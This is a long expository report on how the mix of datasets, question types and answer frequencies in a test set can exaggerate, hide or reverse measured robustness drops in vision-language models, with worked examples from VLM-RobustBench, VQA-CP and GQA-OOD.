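# Dataset composition and balance in robustness evaluations of vision-language models

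## What a robustness evaluation measures and where composition enters

A robustness evaluation of a vision-language model measures how far the model's accuracy falls when researchers deliberately change its input, for example by blurring a photograph, rewording a question or putting a false caption under the picture. Researchers usually report the result as one number, such as a fall of 9 points under blur. That number is an average over the items in the test set, so it depends on the set's composition as well as on the model. Composition means the proportions of items from each dataset and with each question type, answer format and correct answer.

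### Models, test items and perturbations

A vision-language model takes an image and a piece of text and returns an output, usually more text. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides these models into a visual encoder that turns pixels into a sequence of vectors, a language model that reads and generates text, and a connecting mechanism that gives the language model access to the image vectors. The language model has learned so much from text that it can often answer a question about a picture without the picture.

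Most robustness evaluations use visual question answering. Each test item has an image, a question about it and a correct answer. One of Vo's examples asks how many people are on a boat. Researchers run the model on the item and mark its reply right or wrong. They then deliberately change the image or the text, which is called a perturbation, and run the model on the item again.

Image corruption degrades the picture as a bad camera or careless software might, with blur, noise, fog, compression or rotation. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) mixed random noise into whole images, blacked out part of them, and in another test masked only the object that the question asked about. Rewording changes a question's phrasing but keeps its meaning. Conflicting text is a false statement placed beside or inside the picture, such as the caption "a red bus" under a photograph of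 a blue one, and it tests whether the model's answer follows the image or the text. Adversarial change is an alteration chosen because it makes a particular model fail, so the resulting drop in performance estimates what an attacker could achieve. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) separates it from natural corruption, which needs no attacker. A drop under natural corruption such as blur estimates how much ordinary image degradation affects the model.

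Most of these changes preserve the correct answer, but some alter it. Lan and colleagues also replaced the object in the question with an unrelated one, which changed the correct answer from yes to no. The six models they tested still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. Computing accuracy under such a change requires scoring against the new answer.

### Accuracy, drop and the blind baseline

Four quantities recur throughout the subject, and this report defines them as Saxena and colleagues do. The example here is a test set of 200 items.

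- Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged items that the model gets right: 160 of 200, or 80%.
- The drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under the perturbation, in percentage points: with 130 right after blurring (65%), the drop is 15 points.
- The blind baseline is accuracy when the model gets the question without the image: 70 of 200, or 35%.
- Visual gain is clean accuracy minus the blind baseline: 80 − 35 = 45 points.

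Visual gain, the difference between a model's accuracy with and without the image, roughly limits how much accuracy image corruption can take away. If blur wipes out the picture, the model should do about as well as it does with no picture, though a garbled image can sometimes do worse than none. This limit varies widely between datasets. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it, a gain of at least 31 points. In *MMGist* (2026), text-only accuracy reached 66.7% on AI2D, a dataset of school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. A model that gets two thirds of AI2D right from the text alone can lose only about 33 points to image corruption, even if its clean accuracy is perfect.

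The blind run must change only the image. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, follows this rule by removing the image and keeping the prompt and scoring rules the same.

One model's blind baseline is also easy to confuse with the share of items that a pool of models can solve blind. *DatBench* (DatologyAI, 2026) ran 27 models on questions without images and found that over 70% of items in VQA-v2, a set of open-ended questions, were answerable that way. This share tends to be high for multiple-choice questions. If 27 models each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 99.96% of items (1 − 0.75²⁷), which is why *DatBench* sets a more lenient threshold for discarding multiple-choice items than for open-ended ones.

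### Source, question type and answer format

The source of an item is the dataset or benchmark from which the researchers took it. Its question type is the task it sets, such as counting, identifying a colour, checking whether an object is present or reading text in the image. Its answer format is yes/no, multiple choice or open-ended. These three properties are correlated because each benchmark was built for one purpose, even though a question about people on a boat, for example, could be asked in any of the three formats. POPE was built to test whether models claim to see objects that are not there, so every POPE item is a yes/no question about whether something is present.

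The table gives five examples. Their descriptions come from Lan and colleagues, *DatBench*, Saxena and colleagues, and an older survey of robustness tests, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (Li, Gan and Liu, 2020).

| Source | What its items ask for | Answer format |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | whether a named object is in the picture | yes/no |
| VQA-LOL | logical combinations of questions | yes/no |
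| TallyQA | counting | open-ended |
| AI2D | reading science diagrams | multiple choice |
| MMMU-Pro | exam questions across many subjects | multiple choice, ten options |

The DatologyAI team sorted 33 datasets into nine capabilities, such as counting, chart understanding and reading text in street scenes. Most datasets fell under a single capability, but a couple, including MME-RealWorld, were split across several.

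When a model loses more accuracy on AI2D than on POPE, we cannot tell from the source names whether the pictures, the questions or the answer format made the difference. Separating these factors requires data in which they vary independently. The team isolated answer format by removing the options from AI2D questions and asking the models to answer freely. Average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. The scoring also changed, since a language model now judged whether each free reply matched the correct answer, so format may not account for the whole 37-point drop. Benchmarks that contain all three formats, such as the one in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, make such comparisons easier, provided that the kind of question does not change with the format.

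### The pooled drop

A stratum is a group of items alike in some recorded feature, such as source or question type. The drop over all items together, the pooled drop, follows from the strata exactly:

pooled drop = sum over strata of (share of stratum × drop in stratum)

The formula holds because accuracy is a plain mean over items. Each item scores 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not, and the pooled drop is the average, over all items, of the clean score minus the perturbed score. Sorting the items into groups before averaging does not change the total. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, show that accuracy has this property but precision and F1 generally do not, so the formula would not carry over to them.

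Here is an invented test set of 1,000 items with two strata, tested under blur.

| Stratum | Items | Right, clean | Right, blurred | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 800 | 720 (90%) | 688 (86%) | 4 |
| Reading text | 200 | 140 (70%) | 80 (40%) | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 768 (76.8%) | 9.2 |

The formula gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 9.2 points, as expected. If the shares are swapped, to 200 object items and 800 text items, the pooled drop becomes 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 30 = 24.8 points with the same model and the same blur. If *w* is the share of text items, the pooled drop is 4 + 26*w*, so whoever assembles the test set can get any drop from 4 to 30 points by choosing *w*.

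With two strata, the gap between the results of two mixes equals the difference in shares times the difference in drops, here 0.6 × 26 = 15.6 points. Both differences have to be sizeable for composition to change the result much. If the shares differed by only 5 percentage points, the gap would be 1.3 points. *Writing a discussion section*, a guide for medical researchers, applies the same reasoning to age: a sample with a mean age of 54 instead of 52 is unlikely to bias an estimate much, even if the effect under study grows with age.

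### Effect modification, confounding and selection

Composition can affect a result in three ways, which people often confuse. They call for different remedies, and in one of them the measurement is sound.

Suppose researchers test the same 1,000 items clean and blurred, so that each item serves as its own control. Text items make up 20% of both sets, so the mix cannot explain why accuracy fell. The 9.2-point drop is correct for this mix but may be wrong for another. Epidemiologists call this effect modification. Under VanderWeele and Robins's definition, reproduced in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), a variable modifies an effect, measured as a difference, if the treatment does not influence the variable and the difference varies across its values. Question type meets both conditions here, because blurring a picture does not change the question type, and accuracy drops 30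 points on text items but 4 on the others. Hernán and Robins conclude more generally, in *Effect Modification*, that a treatment has no single causal effect, only an effect in a particular population.

*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* gives a similar example from medicine. If smoking harms the gums more in people with poor oral hygiene, a study that recruits only people who go to the dentist regularly will find a smaller effect than exists in the wider population, even if its comparison of smokers with non-smokers is sound.

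An item is its own control only if the perturbation changes one thing. Rewording a question can violate this condition, because the new question may be harder for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, accuracy fell most on questions written afresh from the image, but that drop alone was only suggestive because those questions may have been harder. Withholding the image while keeping each question the same gave a much firmer comparison.

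Confounding is a different problem, which arises when two perturbations, models or conditions are compared on different mixes of items. *Healthy worker effect phenomenon*, a paper on occupational health, gives the standard definition: the measured effect is distorted because the exposure is associated with another factor that influences the outcome. Suppose blur and compression each lower the score by 4 points on object presence and 30 on reading text. One team tests blur on the set with 20% text items, and another tests compression on the set with 80%. The measured drop is then 15.6 points larger for compression than for blur, an apparent vulnerability that comes entirely from the difference in mixes. With slightly different numbers, compression could do less damage than blur on both kinds of item and still look worse overall, which statisticians call Simpson's reversal.

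Li and colleagues used two test sets with edited images and measured how often a model's answers before and after the edit failed to match. For the base version of UNITER, the figure was 8.47 on IV-VQA and 40.67 on CV-VQA. CV-VQA contains only questions with a number as the answer, while IV-VQA contains all types, so the gap mixes the effect of the edits with whatever makes counting hard. It therefore doesn't establish that the edits in CV-VQA are far more disruptive. Comparing CV-VQA with only the number questions in IV-VQA would help separate the two effects, although the edits would still differ.

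Selection here means that items enter or leave the test set because of how a model answered them. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examines a deliberate case, in which the makers of the MMStar benchmark removed questions that language models could solve without the image. Selection can also happen by accident. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions with and without the image, and GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 78.9% of the questions when the image was missing. Computing the gain from the image required a usable reply in both conditions, which left 805 questions for GPT-5.5, and there is no reason to think those 805 resemble the rest. Reweighting the strata corrects a confounded comparison if the strata capture the relevant differences, but it does much less to correct selection, because the drop within each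 stratum describes only the items that passed the filter.

Definitions of selection bias vary. Under one of those collected in *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research*, selection bias occurs whenever a study population fails to represent its target, so the dentist's patients would also be an example.

### The questions a claim is about

Whether 9.2 points is too high or too low depends on the target population, meaning the questions the claim is about. A company that wants to help people read medicine labels might expect 90% of its users' questions to be about text. With the invented strata, the relevant drop is then 4 + 26 × 0.9 = 27.4 points, and the right test set has 90% text items. An evenly balanced set would give 17 points and make the product look safer than it is. An unequal mix is appropriate when it matches the use the claim is about,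 but not when the claim is about vision-language models in general and the mix is whatever the available benchmarks happened to supply.

Recent guidance on AI evaluation asks researchers to state this target. The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about how well the items represent the intended range of tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study name the population, task and setting for which its findings should hold. This advice is about trials with human users, but it applies equally well to a population of questions.

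Once the target is known, the pooled-drop formula can be reused with the target's shares in place of the test set's. Epidemiologists call this standardisation, and *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) sets out what it assumes. The outcome within each stratum must be the same in the target as in the study, which is often doubtful. Here, blur must reduce performance on medicine-label text about as much as it did on the benchmark's text.

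In *From Subgroups to Population Composition*, Cheung, Shi and colleagues (2026) go further and vary the composition itself. Across the children in their survey data, drought raised the risk of stunted growth by 1.4 percentage points. In a hypothetical population where no mother had any education, the estimate was 3.3 points. They repeated the calculation for shares of uneducated mothers from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%, and one could plot a vision-language model's performance drop against the share of text items in the same way. Their method also requires every stratum in the target population to appear in the sample. If many labels in the target population are handwritten and the test set contains no handwriting, no choice of weights will help, and the researchers will have to collect handwritten examples.

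## How the mix of datasets can create or hide a vulnerability

The same change to an image can reduce models' accuracy seven times as much on one benchmark as on another. The proportion of each source in a test set can therefore determine whether a perturbation looks severe or harmless, and which of two models looks more robust. VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues, is a useful example because it applies a large set of image corruptions to two very different benchmarks and reports the results for each separately.

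### One set of corruptions, two benchmarks

The two benchmarks are MMBench, a general multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning about images, and MMMU-Pro, the set of ten-option exam questions. The team applied 49 kinds of image corruption to both. Forty-two of these, including blur, noise, fog and rotation, come in low, medium and high severity. The other seven, such as turning the image upside down, are either on or off. That makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 corrupted settings. Every model also answered the questions with the clean image and with no image. The wording of the questions stayed the same throughout. The team also fixed the random part of each corruption for each item, so all models saw the same corrupted images.

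The main comparison covers nine open-weight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, each of which had to reply with a single letter. To keep the evaluation manageable, the team used a stratified fifth of each benchmark, taking 869 of MMBench's 4,329 items and 532 of MMMU-Pro's 2,658. Stratifying preserved the balance of question categories within MMBench and of subjects within MMMU-Pro, but it did not even out the sizes of the two samples, so MMBench, the larger benchmark, supplies 62% of the combined 1,401 items.

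Here are the drops for four of the on-or-off changes, in percentage points, averaged over the nine models.

| Change to the image | Drop on MMBench | Drop on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |

Saxena and colleagues call a drop of up to 1 point benign, up to 3 mild, up to 10 moderate and anything larger catastrophic. On this scale, colour inversion, which turns a photograph into its negative, is catastrophic on MMBench but mild on MMMU-Pro.

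The evaluation does not pool the two datasets. If they were pooled, with MMBench items making up a share *w* of the total, the drop would be 1.4 + 8.7*w* under inversion and 4.2 + 6.1*w* under vertical flip.

| Share of MMBench items | Pooled drop, inversion | Pooled drop, vertical flip |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 62% (as sampled) | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 4.8 |

A team whose test set was nine-tenths exam questions would report that inversion lowers the score by 2.3 points and call the effect mild. The average would hide a 10.1-point drop on MMBench-like questions. A team with the opposite mix would report a 9.2-point drop, which would needlessly alarm a reader who wanted to use the model on exam questions.

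The 6.8-point drop in the middle row is uncertain because the clean accuracies printed for MMMU-Pro cannot all come from 532 items. One of them is 31.5%, but 167 correct answers out of 532 give 31.4% and 168 give 31.6%. All nine figures fit a set of 324 items. If the scores cover only 324 MMMU-Pro items, MMBench's share rises to about 73% and the pooled drop to 7.7 points. This problem does not affect the size of the drops when the two datasets are read separately, though fewer items would make the MMMU-Pro figures noisier.

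The mix does not always matter this much. Autocontrast, which stretches an image's range of brightness, changed average accuracy by 0.0 points on MMBench and 0.2 on MMMU-Pro, so no choice of *w* could make it look dangerous. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found that the mix also matters more on some benchmarks than others for the ordinary accuracy scores of language models. It measured how evenly performance was spread over the subdomains of 19 benchmarks. Pruning the overrepresented subdomains shifted overall scores substantially on the uneven benchmarks, while scores on the even ones stayed comparatively stable.

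### A reversal built from the same table

In the pooled figures above, vertical flip is worse than inversion in every row. It must be whenever both perturbations use the same mix of datasets, because vertical flip causes the larger drop on each one. The difference is 2.8 − 2.6*w* points, which is positive for every possible *w*.

The lead can disappear when the mixes differ. The next comparison uses the published drops, but nobody ran it as an experiment. Suppose one team tests inversion on a set with 90% MMBench items, while another tests vertical flip on a set with 10% MMBench items.

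| | Inversion | Vertical flip |
|---|---|---|
| Drop on MMBench | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Drop on MMMU-Pro | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Share of MMBench items | 90% | 10% |
| Pooled drop | 9.2 | 4.8 |

Inversion now looks about twice as harmful as vertical flip. If each team used 1,000 items, an average model would lose about 92 right answers under inversion, 91 of them on MMBench, and about 48 under vertical flip, 38 of them on MMMU-Pro. The first team took most of its items from MMBench, while the second took most of its items from MMMU-Pro, where every perturbation in the table does less damage.

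This is Simpson's paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, an association between two variables in a population can be reversed in each of the subpopulations that make it up. In its example, treated patients recover more often than untreated patients overall, but less often among men and less often among women. In the constructed comparison, the perturbation corresponds to the treatment and the dataset corresponds to sex.

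We cannot decide from the arithmetic alone whether to use the pooled figures or the separate ones. The encyclopedia's newer entry, also called *Simpson's Paradox*, therefore treats the mathematics of the paradox separately from its role in causal inference. The causal question is easy here because each team chose its datasets before perturbing any images. The perturbation cannot have influenced the mix, but the mix does influence the drop. The comparison within each dataset is the relevant one for judging which perturbation does more damage.

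The order can reverse even when the mixes are less lopsided than 90% and 10%. If MMBench made up half of the vertical-flip test, the pooled drop for vertical flip would be 7.25 points, and the drop for inversion would be larger once MMBench made up more than 67% of the inversion test. Two teams that each picked a couple of convenient benchmarks could easily have mixes that differ by that much.

One weakness of the example is that vertical flip leads by only 0.2 points on MMBench, less than two items per model. When Saxena and colleagues count the individual answers that changed, both perturbations show the same net loss of 10.4 points, so it is safer to call them tied on MMBench. The pooled comparison would be just as misleading, because it would make one perturbation look half as harmful as the other even though it is equally harmful on MMBench and clearly more harmful on the other dataset.

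Saxena and colleagues avoided the problem by running every corruption on the same items. The risk is greatest when a reader compares figures from different papers. It can also arise within a single study when a perturbation applies to only some of the items, because each perturbation is then tested on its own mix. For instance, shuffling the answer options is possible only with multiple-choice questions, and masking the object named in the question is possible only when the question names one.

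### Rankings of models

Saxena and colleagues rank the nine models by mean corruption error, a measure originally devised for image classifiers. For each kind of corruption, they add up a model's error rates at the three severities and divide by the same sum for a reference model. The score is the average of these ratios over all 49 corruptions, written as a percentage, and lower is better. The reference is the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each dataset, which is Gemma-3-12B on MMBench and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro. Because the references differ, only the ranks are comparable across the two datasets.

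The table sets this measure beside the largest drop that each model suffered in any of the 133 settings.

| Model | Mean corruption error, MMBench | Mean corruption error, MMMU-Pro | Largest drop, MMBench | Largest drop, MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62.9 (1st) | 89.0 (2nd) | 29.4 (joint 2nd) | 14.5 (9th) |
| Molmo2-8B | 78.2 (4th) | 100.0 (joint 7th) | 33.9 (9th) | 5.6 (joint 1st) |
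| InternVL3.5-14B | 92.0 (7th) | 85.0 (1st) | 29.4 (joint 2nd) | 9.6 (5th) |

InternVL3.5-14B ranks seventh of nine models on MMBench and first on MMMU-Pro, both by mean corruption error and by clean accuracy. Mean corruption error counts every wrong answer on the corrupted images, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. Most of the difference between its two error rankings therefore probably reflects its accuracy on each dataset's questions rather than a change in robustness.

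Comparing models by their largest drop removes clean accuracy from the comparison, and the ranks then change even more between datasets. Molmo2-8B has the worst result on MMBench but shares the best on MMMU-Pro, while Qwen3-VL-30B moves from joint second to last. On MMMU-Pro, having the image adds 17.0 points for Qwen3-VL-30B, the highest visual gain of the nine models, but only 7.4 points for Molmo2-8B. Molmo2-8B therefore had little visual gain to lose, so its good rank on MMMU-Pro is weak evidence of robustness.

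These two models also show that, even on a shared test set, the mix of datasets can determine which model looks more vulnerable. Heavy upsampling (enlargement by interpolation) is the worst corruption for most of the models. It lowers Molmo2-8B's score by 33.9 points on MMBench and 5.6 on MMMU-Pro, and Qwen3-VL-30B's by 29.4 and 12.7. On a shared test set with 90% MMBench items, Molmo2-8B would have the larger pooled drop (31.1 points against 27.7), but with 10% its drop would be much smaller than Qwen3-VL-30B's (8.4 against 14.4). The two drops would be equal at 61% MMBench, and at the original samples' 62% they differ by only 0.1 points.

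Both models are tested on identical items, so the comparison is not confounded. Because neither model is more robust on both datasets, their ranking depends on which questions the user cares about. For inversion and vertical flip, by contrast, one perturbation was at least as harmful as the other on every dataset, so testing both on the same mix was enough to rank them correctly.

Aggregate scores hide similar differences in evaluations without perturbation. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared language models across subject and skill categories, and found pairs whose overall accuracies were within 5 points but whose strengths and weaknesses differed.

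### Why the two benchmarks respond differently

Saxena and colleagues suggest that perception depends on the colours in an image while reasoning does not, which would explain why inversion harms performance greatly on MMBench but only slightly on MMMU-Pro. This may be right, but the benchmarks differ in several other ways that could produce the same gap.

**Reliance on the image.** Mean visual gain is 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so corruption can remove roughly four times as much on MMBench. But the actual ratio between the drops depends on the corruption. The drop on MMBench is seven times the drop on MMMU-Pro for inversion, 2.5 times for vertical flip, 1.9 times for horizontal flip, and only 1.5 times for mild glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels (8.1 points against 5.5). Dividing each drop by the visual gain would therefore not remove the difference between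 the two benchmarks.

Accuracy on clean images affects how much of the damage from a perturbation appears as a drop in accuracy. The drop is the share of answers that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. The nine models average 88% on clean MMBench images, so they have few wrong answers that could become right by luck, and almost all of the damage appears in the drop. They average 36% on clean MMMU-Pro images, which leaves fewer right answers to lose and many wrong ones that could change. Under inversion, 12.1% of MMBench items went from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right, compared with 3.7% and 2.4% on MMMU-Pro.

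Inversion reduced the number of correct answers by about 14% on MMBench and 10% on MMMU-Pro, a much smaller difference than between the drops of 10.1 and 1.4 points. Vertical flip reduced it by about 14% on MMBench and 23% on MMMU-Pro, so by this measure it did more harm on MMMU-Pro. I would treat these percentages with caution, because some of the correct answers on MMMU-Pro must have been lucky guesses that any disturbance could change.

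Accuracy can fall further when questions have more answer options. A model that can no longer use the picture and has to guess will be right 10% of the time with ten options and 25% of the time with four. MMMU-Pro has more options per question than MMBench, so this factor alone should have made the MMMU-Pro drops larger.

**Image resolution.** VLM-RobustBench defines the strength of some corruptions in pixels. Its strongest Gaussian blur has a radius of 2.5 pixels, which could wipe out the details of a thumbnail but barely show in a large scan. The same severity level can therefore degrade one dataset's images more than another's. Resolution matters less for inversion and flips, which change images of all sizes in the same way.

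A vertical flip turns text in an image upside down, whereas inversion leaves the letter shapes intact. On a benchmark full of labelled diagrams and tables, the flip might therefore lower performance while inversion has little effect, which is the pattern on MMMU-Pro.

The scoring also keeps the original answer for every corrupted image, which is a problem when the corruption changes the correct answer. If a question asks for the colour of a bus, inversion changes that colour, and a model that correctly describes the new one is marked wrong. Horizontal flips cause the same problem for questions about left and right. The more such questions a dataset has, the more vulnerable the models will appear, even though some of their "errors" accurately describe the altered image.

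MMBench and MMMU-Pro differ in all of these ways at once, so a single comparison between them cannot show which difference is responsible for the gap. Adding more items from the same two benchmarks would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not explain it. To separate the causes, researchers could change one feature at a time, for example by cutting MMMU-Pro's options from ten to four or resizing all images to the same width, or they could test for interactions across many datasets.

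VLM-RobustBench does contain one comparison of the first kind, because it also tested "thinking" versions of two Qwen models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.2% of clean MMMU-Pro items right and lost at most 9.0 points under any corruption. The thinking version got 50.0% right and lost up to 23.1 points. Both versions received the same images, options and text, so these cannot explain the difference.

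Averaged over all 133 settings, the thinking version lost 3.0 points on MMBench and 3.8 on MMMU-Pro. For the ordinary version, the published ratios imply losses of about 2.5 and 0.5 points. MMMU-Pro had looked nearly immune to corruption, but it became the more fragile benchmark once the model could solve more of its questions, so it is hard to treat a small drop as a fixed property of exam-style questions. The comparison is imperfect because the thinking model has different weights and its replies involve random sampling, but a change this large favours the explanations based on clean accuracy and visual gain.

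### Misleading text on four datasets

The same dependence on the source appears when researchers leave the image unchanged and add text that contradicts it. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions from four sources: 1,000 general questions about photographs from VQAv2, 1,000 about scanned documents from DocVQA, 1,000 about mathematical figures from MathVista, and 2,500 about screenshots of phishing pages, in which the model had to name the brand.

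Each question came with three kinds of added text. Matching text supported the correct answer, corrupted text supported a wrong one, and irrelevant text came from random Wikipedia passages. For the first three sources, GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted versions. For a picture of a pizza with green pepper, for instance, the corrupted text replaced the pepper with broccoli. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

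Here are the drops under corrupted text, in points. A negative drop means that accuracy rose.

| Model | VQAv2 | DocVQA | MathVista | Brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | −1.3 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 11.4 | 17.7 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.7 | 33.0 | 26.5 | 3.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 27.0 | 35.6 | 12.0 | 46.0 |
| Mean of all ten | 28.6 | 30.9 | 17.8 | 14.1 |

The mean for brands is approximate because the paper reports two different results for two of the LLaVA-NeXT models. The other set gives a mean of 15.9. The models also date from 2024, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current systems. The variation in the drops between sources is more informative.

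Whether Qwen2-VL-7B or Molmo-7B-D seems more vulnerable depends on whether the test set includes the brand task. Averaged over the other three sources with equal weight on each, Qwen2-VL-7B loses 31.4 points and Molmo-7B-D loses 24.9. With the brand task included and every question weighted equally, Qwen2-VL-7B loses 18.6 points and Molmo-7B-D loses 34.5. The brand task supplies 45% of the questions, so its size alone gives it a large influence on the comparison.

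A small drop on one of these sources can also hide the behaviour the test is meant to detect. Deng and colleagues report a text preference ratio alongside accuracy. They take the items on which a model gives different answers from the image alone and the text alone, then show it the image and text together. The ratio is the number of times the model keeps its text answer divided by the number of times it keeps either answer.

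LLaVA-NeXT-7B follows false text about as readily on MathVista as on the other two datasets. Its ratio under corrupted text is 86% on VQAv2, 88% on DocVQA and 84% on MathVista. Its accuracy drops by 50.8 points on VQAv2, 43.6 on DocVQA and 16.1 on MathVista. The drop is smallest on MathVista because the model answers only 35.8% of those questions correctly to begin with.

This doesn't explain Qwen2-VL-7B's 3.2-point drop on the brand task, where its accuracy without added text is 89.7% and its text preference ratio is only 3%. On that task the model does follow the screenshot rather than the text, although the task may make this easier. Deng and colleagues corrupted the text by inserting an invented name, such as "MobrisPremier", into text extracted from the page's code, rather than by having GPT-4o write a contradiction. They left the rest of the text, which could still mention the real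 brand. The question also included instructions to treat the screenshot as the primary information and to watch for adversarial attacks. The data source and the type of corruption changed together, so the figures cannot show whether Qwen2-VL-7B resists false text about brands better or faced a weaker attempt to mislead it.

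## How question types and unbalanced answers distort robustness results

A test set from a single dataset can still give a misleading drop in accuracy, because it mixes different kinds of questions and some correct answers are much more common than others. If the answer to most questions beginning "Is there a" is "yes", a model can do well by favouring "yes", and a perturbation that makes it answer "yes" more often may raise its accuracy. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers studied this problem mainly by making answer frequencies differ between the training and test sets.

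### VQA-CP and the reversed answers

The best-known attempt was VQA-CP ("Changing Priors"), which appeared in 2018. It labels each VQA v2 question by its first words, such as "what sport", using 65 labels in all. Items with the same label and correct answer form a group, and each group is assigned at random to training or test. An answer that is common after certain opening words in training therefore tends to be rare after them in the test set. A model that has only learned to say "tennis" whenever a question begins with "what sport" would do badly.

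Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found a flaw in this design. Answer frequencies in the test set were roughly the inverse of those in the training set, so anyone who knew this could score well by favoring answers that were rare in training.

To demonstrate it, they wrote a method that ignores the image and guesses. It counts how often each answer follows each question opening in training, then picks an answer at random with probability proportional to the reciprocal of its count. Suppose 90 training questions with some opening have the answer "yes" and 10 have "no", while the test set has the opposite proportions. Guessing "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time would be right on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of test questions. The reciprocals 1/90 and 1/10 give "yes" a 10% chance and "no" a 90% chance, which raises the accuracy to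 82%.

The real results were close to this invented case. The table gives percentage accuracy on the VQA-CP test set for the three question types in the VQA datasets: yes/no, number and everything else.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at training frequencies | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 10.44 |
| Random guesses at inverted frequencies | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 |
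| Trained model (BUTD) | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 |
| BUTD with its top answer removed | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 |
| Learned-Mixin+H, a published method | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 52.01 |

The inverted guesses beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. In the fourth row, discarding BUTD's most likely answer raised its overall accuracy by 1.8 points, even though it halved accuracy on "other" questions. The published scores imply that the test set had about 30% yes/no questions, 15% number questions and 55% others. Discarding the top answer therefore added roughly 14 points to overall accuracy through yes/no and number questions and subtracted about 12 through the others.

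Two common practices hid the problem. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set. They also checked ordinary performance only after retraining on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are more balanced and inverting their frequencies has little effect. After this retraining, the inverted guesses scored 64.11% on yes/no questions and the ordinary guesses 65.55%. The gap was much larger on 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's own training data, where the inverted guesses scored 55.36% and the ordinary guesses 70.10%.

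Teney and colleagues recommended analysing only the "other" questions, which have more than a thousand possible answers, so random guessing almost never works. This choice affects which method looks best. When they tried two strengths of a simple training penalty on BUTD, the stronger version had higher overall accuracy (55.37% against 51.15%), but the weaker one did better on "other" questions (45.99% against 44.20%). However, results on "other" questions don't show how robustly a model answers yes/no questions.

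### Rare answers and nine kinds of shift

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, did not change the training data but compared how well models do on common and rare answers in the test data. A model that has learned that roses are red will answer most questions about the colour of roses correctly but fail when the rose is blue. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, uses GQA, a dataset of real photographs with automatically generated questions. GQA sorts related questions into small groups, such as those about objects on walls.

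The team kept only groups with uneven answers. For a group with *d* possible answers, whose shares are *p*₁ to *p*_d, they computed the normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −(sum of *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *d*

This measure equals 1 when all answers are equally common and approaches 0 as one answer accounts for nearly all of them. Only groups scoring below 0.9 were kept. A group with two possible answers meets that threshold when the more common answer makes up more than about 68% of the total.

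Within each remaining group, an answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the group's average answer. For example, a group of 100 questions about objects on walls might have the answers "painting" (60), "mirror" (25), "clock" (10) and "star" (5). The average answer occurs 25 times, so the threshold is 30 and every answer except "painting" is rare.

The test set has 2,796 questions, 1,063 of which have rare answers. Kervadec and colleagues tested the BUTD model on it, both alone and with methods designed to stop a model from relying on answer frequencies. Learned-Mixin, for example, adds a second predictor during training, based only on how common each answer is for that type of question, so that the main model doesn't need to learn these frequencies. The researchers remove the second predictor for the test.

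| Model | Common answers | Rare answers | Gap | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 49.1 | 42.1 | 7.0 | 40.1 |
| BUTD with RUBi | 40.8 | 35.7 | 5.1 | 44.2 |
| BUTD with Learned-Mixin | 35.9 | 32.2 | 3.7 | 52.0 |

Learned-Mixin has the best VQA-CP score and the smallest accuracy gap between common and rare answers, but it is less accurate on rare answers than BUTD alone. The gap shrank because accuracy on common answers fell even further. The small gap is therefore weak evidence of robustness, as is Molmo2-8B's small drop on MMMU-Pro.

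The accuracy gap between common and rare answers is measured on different questions, so the rare-answer questions might simply be harder. However, they do not seem to need harder reasoning, because a model given a correct list of the objects in the picture, instead of the picture, was almost equally accurate however rare the answer was. Unusual objects may still be harder to recognise.

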